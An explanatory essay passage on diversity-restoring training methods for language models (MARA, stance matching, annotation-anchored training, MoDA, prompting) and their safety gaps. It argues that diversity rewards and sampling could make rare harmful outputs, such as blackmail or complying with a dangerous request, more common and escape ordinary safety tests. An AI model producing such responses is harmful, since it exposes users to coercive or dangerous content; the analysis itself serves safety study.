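The software also has to preserve a target share of zero. Dierking and colleagues add 0.001 to every target share before rescaling, because the formula fails if a share is zero. If a developer added blackmail as a third category and kept their settings (κ = 1 and β = 0.01), blackmail would make up about one in 2,500 responses at the optimum, even with the correct reward of 0. Such smoothing is harmless on a seven-point scale of acceptable opinions, but it would raise the probability of a category that should never appear from negligible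 to noticeable.

Nobody has measured whether these predictions hold. GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on numbers, creative chat and molecules, Zhu and colleagues used mathematics and code, and Li and colleagues used puzzles and reasoning tests. Neither run of stance-distribution matching included a count of harmful responses. The bias scores that Go and colleagues reported come closest to a safety measure, but they are averages, which provide little information about rare responses. It is therefore unknown whether any of these methods made rare harmful responses more or less common.

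### Making variety depend on an input

Two methods from 2026 leave the choice of response to something that the model reads or writes before it answers. In annotation-anchored training, Springer and colleagues separate what a response is about, z, from how the model expresses it:

P(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) · Q(y | x, z)

R comes from pretraining on varied documents, and Q comes from SFT on good responses. During pretraining, each document begins with a short annotation that lists details such as its topic and the people in it. During SFT, the model reads the prompt, an annotation and a response, but the loss covers only the response, so training does not directly narrow the choice of annotations. When a user asks for a story, the model first writes an annotation, then a story that matches it.

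This reduced the loss of diversity to as little as a sixth of what standard SFT caused. On stories, a 2.5-billion-parameter model closed about 85% of the diversity gap with its base model, and the method worked better in larger models. Springer and colleagues also report a better trade-off between diversity and quality than with SFT. The main practical drawback is that developers have to annotate the pretraining data, so they can't apply the method to a finished model.

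The method preserves the variety of the web, including its harmful parts. If 1% of pretraining annotations for workplace disputes concerned blackmail, SFT could not directly make them rarer. Safety would depend on Q, that is, on whether the model had learned to respond well to harmful annotations, which are rare in ordinary demonstrations. Developers could add such examples or filter the annotations before the model answers. Annotations at least make a harmful choice visible before the response begins.

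*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces MoDA, which puts a numbered role, such as "You are role 3", in the system prompt. During training, the model answers each question in six different roles. Each response earns a quality reward, plus a diversity reward equal to its distance in meaning from the most similar of the other five. A response gets the diversity reward only if it passes a quality gate, which the method sets using the scores of five responses from the original model. When the prompt contains no role, the model is meant to behave as usual.

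The title refers to a test in which Qwen3-8B named a shade of blue 100 times. It gave 40 different shades after MoDA training, up from 18. On tests of creative writing and scientific ideas, semantic diversity rose by 155.5%, and average accuracy on general-ability tests rose by 10.3 percentage points. There was no measured loss of quality, but the training included a quality reward that could have raised accuracy by itself.

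None of the 11 tasks in the evaluation tests how the model handles harmful requests, and the diversity reward could favor complying with them. If five roles refuse a dangerous request in nearly the same words, each refusal earns almost no diversity reward. Unless the quality gate blocks it, a sixth role that complies earns a large reward because its response is far from all the refusals. Testers would also have to sample every role separately, because a small change to a prompt can change its query risk by orders of magnitude.

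### Prompting and sampling without retraining

Developers may not need any of these objectives if prompts can restore the lost variety. Verbalized sampling, in which a developer prompts the model for several responses at once, already recovers much of that variety without further training or any change to the model's default behavior. Developers can also use it only where variety is welcome, such as for story ideas.

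Results vary between techniques, though. String Seed of Thought, which has a model use a random string as a source of variety, produced 16 shades of blue in the comparison above, slightly fewer than the original model did. Springer and colleagues found that stories written after brainstorming ideas were also less varied than the base models' stories.

Sampling methods also have to distinguish view B from blackmail. In the opening example, a temperature of 2 made view B only slightly more common but made blackmail almost seven times as common. Asking for unusual answers could similarly bring out responses that training had made rare for good reason, and a safety test of the ordinary prompt would not reveal this. Screening the extra responses would help, but it would take the same judgement about harm that MARA's reward model needs. Prompting also doesn't help people who don't know that another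 view exists.

### Who decides what deserves coverage

With MARA, the developer sets the threshold, and the reward model's scores determine which responses reach it. The boundary is sharp. If view B scored 0.79 instead of 0.9 in the till example, its share would fall from half of all responses to about one in two billion. When the range of rewards is unknown, GX-Chen and colleagues suggest setting the threshold at a high percentile of the rewards in each batch, as they did for creative chat. Some responses will always reach a percentile threshold, even if every response in the batch is bad.

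Stance-distribution matching requires the developer to specify explicitly what share of responses should take each stance. Dierking and colleagues leave open how to choose these shares. In both of their runs, the target share for the neutral midpoint was zero, so a fall in neutral answers from 24% to 14% in one run counted as progress. For advice, this change could make responses worse, because a response that explains both sides serves a single user better than a strong opinion chosen at random.

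Someone also has to decide which questions should receive a range of answers. In these runs, the relevance judge assessed whether people at opposite ends of a cultural dimension would answer a question differently, but not whether both answers were acceptable. People who put loyalty to the group first might well disagree with others about whether to hide a relative's crime from the police. Such a question could therefore pass the test, and the training would then reward the model for sometimes advising people to hide the crime.
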